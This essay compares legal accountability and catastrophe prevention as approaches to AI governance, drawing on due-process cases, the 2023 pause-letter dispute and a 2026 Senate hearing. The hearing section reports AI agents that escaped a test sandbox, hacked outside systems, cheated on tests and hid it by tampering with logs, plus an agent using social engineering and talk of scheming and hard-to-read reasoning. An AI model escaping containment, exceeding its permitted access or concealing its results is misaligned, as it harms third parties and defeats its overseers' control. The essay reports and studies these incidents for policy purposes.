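# Legal accountability and catastrophe prevention as two approaches to AI governance

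## What the two approaches are and who holds them

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and institutions through which governments, courts and companies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many lawyers take an accountability-centred approach, in which AI rules should give the people affected by a system rights, reasons, procedures and remedies against an identifiable party who has to answer to them. Many AI safety researchers, who study how advanced systems could do large-scale damage, take an outcome-centred approach, in which AI rules should reduce the total expected harm from the technology, above all by making a catastrophe less likely. The two groups often want different laws, and sometimes want the same law for different reasons.

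Two cases show the contrast. In the first, a public agency uses an algorithm to assess claims for home care and turns down a disabled woman who needs it. In the second, a company is about to release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), and its testers suspect that the model could help a small group carry out a biological attack. Nobody has suffered an injury in the second case, and perhaps nobody will.

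Both cases have close real-world parallels. Kaminski (2023) described NarxCare in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. American doctors and pharmacists consult this software before they supply opioid painkillers, and at least eight states use it to give each patient an overdose risk score. The patients it flags for "doctor shopping" are often people with cancer, who have to see several specialists, and doctors who fear losing their licences have good reason to turn them away. As for the attack, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* that language models could already give detailed instructions for selecting, obtaining and releasing pandemic viruses.

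### Four questions put to each approach

The two approaches count harm differently. For an accountability-minded lawyer, the agency harmed the woman when it withheld care that the law promised her. Refusing to tell her why would be a separate wrong, even if the decision were correct. An outcome-minded analyst adds her loss to everyone else's. Kaminski gives the mathematical definition of risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human clerks wrongly rejected 3,000 claims a year and that the agency wrongly rejects 2,000 with the algorithm. The analyst would say the agency should keep the algorithm because it reduces wrongful rejections by 1,000 a year. But the woman may be someone a clerk would have accepted, and the lower total does not remedy her loss.

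The same arithmetic applies to people who have not yet been harmed. If the model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths. A safeguard that halves that chance prevents 50 expected deaths, although probably nobody will ever be able to name a person it saved.

Kaminski, a law professor, objects that this way of counting hides the differences between people and favours whatever is easy to measure. One of her examples is an algorithm that selected patients for extra medical attention by using their costs to estimate their needs. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated them healthier than they were. The researchers who exposed this asked, in effect, for a less biased algorithm. The same problem could be described as a number of individual patients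 who did not get care, and Kaminski argues that the choice of description influences the choice of law.

It is easier to establish who may complain when a known person is harmed than when the victims of an attack are in the future. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum that can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun's model is Magna Carta, under which the English barons elected 25 of their number in 1215. Any four of these could bring a grievance to the king and demand redress, backed by armed force. Kun argues that there is no accountability without the sanction. The definition in *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, also includes correction and redress when harm occurs.

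The woman's case fits this scheme well, with the agency as agent and a court or tribunal as forum. Before an attack, however, there is no complainant, and courts generally hear a claim only from somebody with standing, a legal entitlement to bring it that usually depends on a personal injury or loss. People focused on outcomes care much less about who raises the alarm, who could be a tester, a forecaster or a worried employee, so long as a regulator acts on the warning. The drawback is that a regulator who ignores the warning may have wronged nobody in particular. Kaminski adds that people who each bear a small share of a large risk find it hard to organise and be heard.

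The two approaches also rely on different evidence. The woman's lawyer wants records showing what data the agency held about her, what rule the algorithm applied and which official signed the letter, all of which concern something that has already happened. Anyone who wants to prevent the attack has to argue about the future, using tests of what the model can do, forecasts, expert estimates and comparisons with other dangerous technologies. Each camp tends to find the other's evidence weak. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records the criticism that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. The obvious reply is that the best evidence for a court would be the attack itself, which prevention is meant to stop.

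Finally, the two approaches differ in what a good rule achieves. If accountability works, the woman learns the reasons, has the decision overturned or gets money, and the agency changes its practice. Kun stresses the change in practice because rewards and punishments are tools for steering future behaviour, so accountability looks forward as well as back. But even an excellent appeals procedure for home-care claims does nothing to stop a pathogen. If an outcome-centred rule works, fewer people die or go without care, and it can succeed completely without anybody receiving a hearing or compensation. Kaminski counts this as a standing weakness of risk regulation. It rarely compensates the injured, and without their lawsuits the regulator loses a source of information about what is going wrong.

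### The legal terms

Tort law lets an injured person claim money, called damages, from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The usual ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. According to AIhub, the claimant must identify an actor, establish a duty and connect a breach of that duty to an injury. Suppose the attack happens and the families of the dead sue the AI company. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that a reasonable developer would have tested the model further or held it back, and that this failure led to the deaths even though somebody else released the pathogen. AI makes such a case harder than most. The obstacles Kaminski lists include systems that outsiders cannot inspect, harms that no programmer foresaw and the cost of experts to explain either.

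Under strict liability the families would not have to prove negligence, because whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. The classic examples are keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite, and an essay in Noema argues that strict liability should also cover developing frontier AI. The same essay explains that the threat of having to pay compensation deters only up to a point. A company whose system killed a million people would exhaust its insurance and go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, so it has no financial reason to care whether the possible toll is one million or ten million. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a defendant who cannot pay.

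An injunction is a court order to do or not do something. A court might order the agency to reconsider the woman's claim. It might also order the company to keep the model off the market, though judges want strong grounds for forbidding something because of an injury that has not yet occurred.

Courts award damages after the harm, or *ex post*. Licences, compulsory tests and technical standards apply before it, or *ex ante*. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before a company may sell it. This distinction is a poor match for the one between accountability and catastrophe prevention. Kun counts audits and regulation among the ways to hold a company answerable, and either can begin before anyone is hurt. Kaminski notes that over the past half-century, scholars influenced by economics have come to see tort law as a form of risk regulation, since a firm that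 expects to pay for accidents will spend money on avoiding them.

### Who reasons in which way

Civil-rights and data-protection lawyers mostly hold the accountability-centred view, as do many researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies bias, fairness and transparency in systems already in use. The outcome-centred view is common among forecasters, alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and evaluators (who test models for dangerous abilities).

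The split is visible in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. Ethics papers treated governance mainly as a way to assign liability and maintain accountability, and only they used the vocabulary of missing recourse, where people harmed by a decision have nowhere to appeal. Safety papers treated governance mainly as a way to make systems robust and reliable, and only they used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. In total, 95.4% of the papers neither engaged with the other field's positions nor connected its concerns with their own. That figure is less precise than it looks, though it still represents a very large majority, because a language model classified the papers and the two researchers agreed with it only moderately until they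 had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores.

Researchers in the two fields also rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analyzed co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Some of this is unremarkable, since people write papers with others who study the same thing. It is more telling that about 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

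### The quarrel of 2023

The division became a public quarrel over the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

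The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors rejected the campaign. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Their joint reply was published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where their colleague Timnit Gebru works. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harm to the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

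The two sides' written demands overlapped, since the pause letter also asked for auditing, certification and "liability for AI-caused harm". They disagreed about which harms come first and who the actor is. The letter warned of "digital minds" that nobody can control, and which cannot be sued. According to Murray's report for the University of California, a third group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, filed a complaint that same month asking the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate OpenAI and suspend its language models. The complaint sought a halt but followed the accountability approach, because it was made against a named company and before a body with power over it.

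Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, interpreted the quarrel as a contest for attention. Häggström writes openly from the safety side and had expected equal hostility in both directions, but found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came mostly from ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's counts show a similar imbalance, though both shares are small: 1.48% of ethics papers rejected the safety framing outright, compared with 0.34% of safety papers that rejected the ethics framing. It is doubtful that talk of extinction takes attention away from ethics. Häggström cites one review in which attention to AI ethics rose after the spring of 2023, and one experiment in which people exposed to safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems, but considers neither conclusive.

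Bristow and colleagues trace the dispute instead to the probability each side gives to AI that nobody can control. A six-month pause is a distraction if that probability is negligible, but a small sacrifice if it is a few per cent. Better evidence could narrow this disagreement, and the 2023 charge that the technology was mostly hype already looks much less plausible. Evidence will do less to resolve the other disagreement they describe, over whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or to attend first to those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

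A version of the argument returned in July 2026, when more than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter organised by employees of frontier AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Scott (2026) compared it with a letter that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had released four days earlier, which supported models that institutions can download and modify. Scott argued that the two letters point toward the same future, although they seem to contradict each other.

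### Why training is a poor guide, and the camp that resists both

Supporters of the two approaches do not divide neatly by profession. Gebru is a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, her co-author on *Stochastic Parrots*, is a linguist. Staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center signed a 2023 statement from the FAccT conference, the main meeting of the accountability-minded researchers, as did a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

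Some legal scholars also focus on outcomes. Law-and-economics scholars judge a liability rule by the accidents it prevents. Kolt (2024) argued for regulation on similar grounds, because the organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it does. Arbel and seven other legal scholars went further and proposed "AI safety law" as a field concerned with large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom". They see the alignment problem as a new form of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests.

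Some safety organisations, such as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), specialise entirely in law. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that whole bureaucracies could be replaced by AI systems that never fear prosecution and that cover their tracks. The two approaches are hard to separate in this paper because the catastrophic risk it describes is the loss of accountability. Whether legal training still pushes people towards one approach is a question for the empirical studies.

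A third camp puts innovation first and resists the rules that both approaches produce. According to Fortune (2025), this camp wants to build and deploy AI as fast as possible because it believes that speed brings growth, scientific breakthroughs and national advantage, while caution does more harm than good. It also argues that if superintelligence is coming anyway, the United States should get there before China. This is also an argument from outcomes, since it counts the benefits lost through delay as a harm. Whether weighing the outcomes favours speed depends largely on how likely one thinks disaster is. The AI Now Institute, a research group on the accountability side, sees the camp's position as a campaign to make regulation look like needless friction. In July 2025, Fortune judged that this outlook had pushed both ethics and safety to the margins of US policy.

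The innovation-first camp has since weakened. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts six groups in American AI politics and describes the best-funded innovation-first organization, Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Its backers, who include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, want one federal law to replace state AI laws. The group started with more than $100 million, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that it received no new donations in the quarter before the November 2026 midterms. By Gage's count, innovation-first committees spent $27.9 million on those elections, while their safety-minded and populist opponents spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*,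 reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost.

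## Lawyers and safety researchers at the September 2026 Senate hearing on AI agents

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 gave both camps the same facts to reason from. The company was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model used only internally, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, AI systems that work through a task over many steps with little supervision, in a test environment meant to have no internet access. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' real abilities. The agents got past the isolation, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to do either, and according to OpenAI,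 they were trying to solve the test problems.

According to later testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In May its agents began messaging one another by an unexpected route, and in early July they caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. A negligence lawyer would want evidence of both the warnings and the guardrails, because it suggests that the company could have foreseen the break-in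 and had a precaution available. A safety researcher would use the same evidence to ask which other internal tests run without those guardrails.

PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) covered similar events at two other developers, Anthropic and Meta. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security think tank IST, describes how an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude used social engineering, the manipulation of people, during cyber tests that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. By the end of September, companies had admitted that their models had hacked systems including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

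The total number of incidents is unknown. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had documented 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Not all of these were break-ins, since the count includes agents that only faked results or acted against a user's intentions. The count may also be too low, because companies don't have to report what they find. CNAS (2026), a think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

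### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, the day before the Senate hearing, AI executives met privately with President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The White House then announced that they had signed a voluntary agreement, which LaCasse calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The signatories accepted that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and listed controls and audits that companies should adopt. Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

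"Responsible" here means having a duty, not having to answer to someone for failing in it. The commitment falls short of Kun's definition of accountability because no outside body can punish a company that breaks it. Someone who cares only about outcomes could judge it less harshly, since a voluntary promise that companies keep prevents as much harm as a law would. But that person would still need a way to check that companies keep it.

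Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, objected that AI companies were lobbying for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He saw the exemption as permission to collude while avoiding responsibility for the damage. The two approaches conflict over this exemption. Companies that want to slow down together may need to make agreements that antitrust law forbids, and a lawmaker who wants to hold each company accountable for its own conduct has good reason to distrust such agreements.

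### What the five witnesses asked for

A subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held the hearing. The committee's official record, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists five witnesses. Paul Ohm is a law professor at Georgetown University. Chris Painter is president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Kurt Gaudette is a senior vice president at Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

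| Witness | Problem | Remedy | Who would act | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm | Gaps and uncertainty in the law on harm by agents | Civil claims, with strict liability for the gravest harms | Congress, courts, regulators and injured people | Mostly after harm |
| Hobbhahn | Models that deceive people, and weakening tools for catching them | Outside evaluators inside companies, monitoring, readable reasoning records | Congress, developers and evaluators | During development and use |
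| Painter | Too little reliable information about what agents do | Incident tracking and independent investigations, as METR has proposed | Developers and outside researchers | After one incident, to prevent the next |
| Kokotajlo | A race to automate AI research | Compulsory disclosure and less computing power for that research | The US government | Immediately |
| Gaudette | Faster and easier attacks on poorly defended utilities | Better information sharing and a clear federal contact | Congress, federal agencies and utilities | Before and during attacks |

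Ohm asked which laws covered a breach that had already happened. State negligence and product-liability law might apply, as might federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Ohm praised the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, for its ability to adapt to new situations. But Ohm preferred a clear statute, and told Liu's outlet, Tech Policy Press, that relying on existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law".

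Criminal law is harder to apply because prosecutors often have to prove intent. No OpenAI employee appears to have intended the break-in, and a court cannot convict the agents. Ohm therefore suggested changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. Ohm also recommended strict liability for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which caused no reported injuries. Ohm's strict liability proposal resembles an earlier one by LawAI, which would apply when AI contributes to attacks on infrastructure or harm from weapons of mass destruction.

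Holding companies liable under consumer-protection law looks more promising than it did two years ago. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected in 2024 when the agency penalised the maker of a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. Ferguson thought the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer for what others might do with a general tool. In October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that consumer-protection liability extends to the actions of a company's agents, though criminal hacking law may not.

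Lawsuits also appeal to people who want fewer rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new regulation to keep AI safe, while experts doubted that current law covers rogue agents. If those doubts are justified, the public could end up with neither effective lawsuits nor preventive rules. Ohm has faith in the common law but avoids that gap by also asking for new legislation rather than leaving matters to the courts.

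The three safety researchers focused more on what a more capable system might do next than on who should be held liable for what happened in July. Hobbhahn's main worry was "scheming", which *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) defines as a model knowingly deceiving humans to pursue its own goals while hiding its abilities and intentions. Outsiders usually test a finished model shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Hobbhahn therefore asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers work inside a company with the same access as employees.

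Hobbhahn also wanted companies to preserve a readable chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. When asked how soon models would communicate in ways that people cannot clearly interpret, Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen partly unintelligible reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. Hobbhahn thought that training other models to translate such reasoning would be a brittle solution. If so, keeping records of the reasoning will not be enough, and a useful law might have to restrict how companies train their models.

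In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) focused on establishing the facts, telling senators that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed in AI systems. Painter said that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days hiding it, partly by interfering with logs, and that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of that larger effort. Under METR's published proposal, companies would track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers could run the models involved and examine their training data.

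METR's investigation shows why access matters. Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that OpenAI let METR examine only one of several incidents and gave it six days on site. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents. They called for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony.

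Kokotajlo's other proposal is the hardest to express as a legal claim. Citing estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, Kokotajlo suggested cutting that share to something like 10%. No injured person could ask a court for that today, because a company does not wrong anybody just by using half its computing power for research. The case for the cut depends on a forecast. Kokotajlo guessed that there is about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028, with groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would then depend on explanations written by AI to know what was going on. A guess of 50% is a weak basis for such a burdensome rule, unless even a much lower probability would justify it.

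Several senators objected that restraint would help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents operate freely. Kokotajlo argued that slower American progress would slow Chinese progress too. The objection applies most strongly to a direct limit on research, but it also partly applies to Ohm's proposals, because heavy liability raises costs.

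Gaudette spoke from the perspective of potential victims. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system helped an attacker look for a way into the network that runs the equipment. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a protection that neither a damages award nor a test of an AI model would have provided. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, and asked for better information sharing and help from the government.

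### Where they agreed

According to LaCasse, the witnesses mostly agreed that frontier systems will outgrow their developers' ability to control them, even in test environments. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had already said that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment. Ohm shared the researchers' urgency and said that the country could not wait years for a complete system of AI law. Ohm, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo and Gaudette all wanted the federal government to do more than collect promises.

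Lawyers and safety researchers also need similar evidence. Kokotajlo asked for compulsory disclosure of incident logs, Hobbhahn for reasoning records and METR for access to models and training data. Someone suing under Ohm's proposals would want much of this material to prove what a company knew and when. The two uses require different rules, because a monitor has to read an agent's reasoning quickly enough to stop the agent, while a court may need an unaltered record years later. Liability could also reduce disclosure, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write less down.

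### Why the hearing is weak evidence about training

The contrast between Ohm and the safety researchers closely matches the two approaches. But a subcommittee invites witnesses for their expertise, so Ohm, a law professor, could be expected to talk about law. Hawley had announced plans with Senator Chris Murphy for a liability bill aimed at hacking by AI agents, and the subcommittee wanted to know how existing law would apply. Almost any lawyer would have discussed liability in response.

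The witnesses' jobs explain their advice at least as well as their degrees do. METR investigates incidents and wants more investigations. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators and says it has been taking steps to become one. Dragos works in industrial cybersecurity, and Gaudette talked about utilities' defences. Their advice may still be right, since people often choose work they think is important, but five such witnesses cannot show how professional training affects a person's view of risk.

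Other lawyers focused more on prevention in responding to the same incident. The day before the hearing, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which calls on the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. On the same day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI for an injunction against further unauthorised access, without seeking damages. Hawley, a former attorney general of Missouri, wants developers to pay for the harm they cause but has also proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI. A fairer test of how training affects these views would put the same questions about the incident to lawyers and engineers who had not been invited to speak for their field.

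## How legal accountability works for individual decisions

Accountability law is most developed where an organisation makes a decision about a particular person. Lawyers have a well-tested sequence of steps for a refused claim, such as the claim for home care that the agency turned down. The July break-in was more awkward for them, partly because nobody had made a decision about Hugging Face.

### From decision to remedy

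After the decision, the agency has to notify the woman, give its reasons, let her answer them and allow an independent review. If she wins, she gets a remedy, such as the care itself or back payments. In the United States, due process guarantees these steps. The Constitution requires it before government takes away a person's life, liberty or property, and courts count benefits that a statute promises as property.

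The most demanding version comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 US Supreme Court case about cutting off welfare payments. The Court held that before payments stop, the recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons and a chance to confront witnesses and argue in person, with her own lawyer if she wants one. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the decision.

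Each step depends on the ones before it. A letter that says only "claim refused" gives the woman nothing to argue against. If the letter says that the agency counted her daughter as a full-time carer, she can show that the daughter moved away in March. Testing the algorithm would probably never have revealed this error, because the move was not in the data.

### How much procedure a person is due

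Hearings cost money, so courts need a way to decide when someone should get one. U.S. courts use a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his medical reports, told him that he seemed to have recovered, invited a reply and then stopped the payments. He could have a hearing afterwards, with retroactive benefits if he won, but a final decision would take more than a year. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

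The Court said that judges should consider three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the extra safeguards would require.

Roughly, a safeguard is worth having if the reduction in the probability of error, multiplied by the loss from an error, is greater than the cost of the safeguard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hearing prevents a wrongful cut-off in 1 case out of 20 and that a wrongful cut-off costs the person $15,000. The hearing is then worth $750 per case, so it is justified at a cost of $500 but not at $1,000. An analyst focused on outcomes would do the same calculation. In the leading American case on fair procedure, the justices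 also weighed error rates against cost, though they did not claim that kind of precision and wrote that more was at stake than an ad hoc weighing of costs against claimants' interests.

The majority ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disabled workers were usually less desperate than people on welfare and that doctors' reports could be judged well enough on paper. The two sides disagreed about the error rate. Eldridge's supporters cited 58.6%, the share of decisions reversed among those appealed to a hearing. The government preferred 3.3%, the share of all denials reversed at that stage. The share of denials reversed at any stage was 12.2%. All three figures leave out mistakes that nobody appealed.

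The Court also wrote that procedure should suit most cases, not the rare exceptions. Justice Brennan's dissent described one such exception. After the payments stopped, Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

### Adapting the steps to software

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is the classic account of what happens to this sequence when agencies automate their decisions. Some systems kept no record of the rules they had applied, so nobody could write a proper notice. Hearing officers tended to assume the computer was right. Programmers changed the rules when they translated them into code, which amounted to making new policy without public debate.

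Citron also found a flaw in the *Mathews* test. Finding out why a program made a mistake is expensive, but the same mistake may affect thousands of people. If an expert's examination costs $100,000 and the claimant stands to lose $5,000, a judge who considers only that case will refuse to order the examination. If the same bug has affected 3,000 people, the examination could prevent $15 million in losses. Citron wanted judges to count the benefit of those future corrections.

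She also proposed more practical remedies. Automated systems should keep audit trails that record the facts and rules behind every small decision. Hearing officers should have training in how people over-trust computers, and should explain how far they relied on the program. Agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, such as whether someone has extenuating circumstances.

Constitutional due process restrains governments, but not the private companies that also make decisions about loans and jobs. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They wanted this right to supplement advance rules for whole systems, which were the focus of American proposals at the time. Such a right should give affected people the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, which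 is usually called contestability.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A separate article entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

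The word "solely" created an obvious loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts, and argued that the banks using the scores made the decisions. Under that argument, a rejected borrower would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA had no duty to explain a decision it had not made. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

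In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court said the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the credit company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

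The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for some high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

American state law changed more sharply in 2026. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining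 provisions are mostly the due-process sequence. Particle.news' digest *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists notice, an explanation, a right to correct data and meaningful human review. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

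Colorado chose individual rights instead of system-wide duties, whereas Kaminski and Urban wanted both. A rejected job applicant will be able to ask for a human review, but the statute no longer requires the employer to check whether its software rejects one group more often than another.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's automated search for unemployment fraud broke down at almost every step of the sequence. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency turned on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and let it decide fraud cases for nearly two years. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency was under financial pressure after the 2008 recession and that auditors had found it was failing to collect fraud penalties.

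The decision rule itself was bad. MiDAS recorded fraud if a person reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned money, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal ruling based on the claimants' allegations. Suppose somebody earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaged over the quarter's thirteen weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so an honest report of no income looks false. This kind of averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

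The agency also failed to give claimants adequate notice or reasons. It sent multiple-choice questionnaires to their online accounts, which many had stopped using once their benefits ended, and the questionnaires did not explain why it suspected them. MiDAS treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. Teddy Broe, one of the claimants in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), missed the messages, and the agency assessed more than $8,000 against him and took his tax refunds.

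In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested online in time, but the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void" and then returned the money.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the state's own count in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency had accused 49,910 people of fraud, some of them more than once. Appeals had settled 4,955 cases. The agency reviewed another 62,784 that had not been appealed and reversed about 44,000, or 70%. It reversed 85% of the findings the computer had made alone and 44% of those an investigator had also handled. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage,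 when officials had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases reviewed, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The agency had reasons to present its record favorably, but even by its own account it had falsely accused tens of thousands of people of dishonesty, which brought heavy penalties. Prosecutors had also charged some of the accused with crimes, and the state dropped the charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017).

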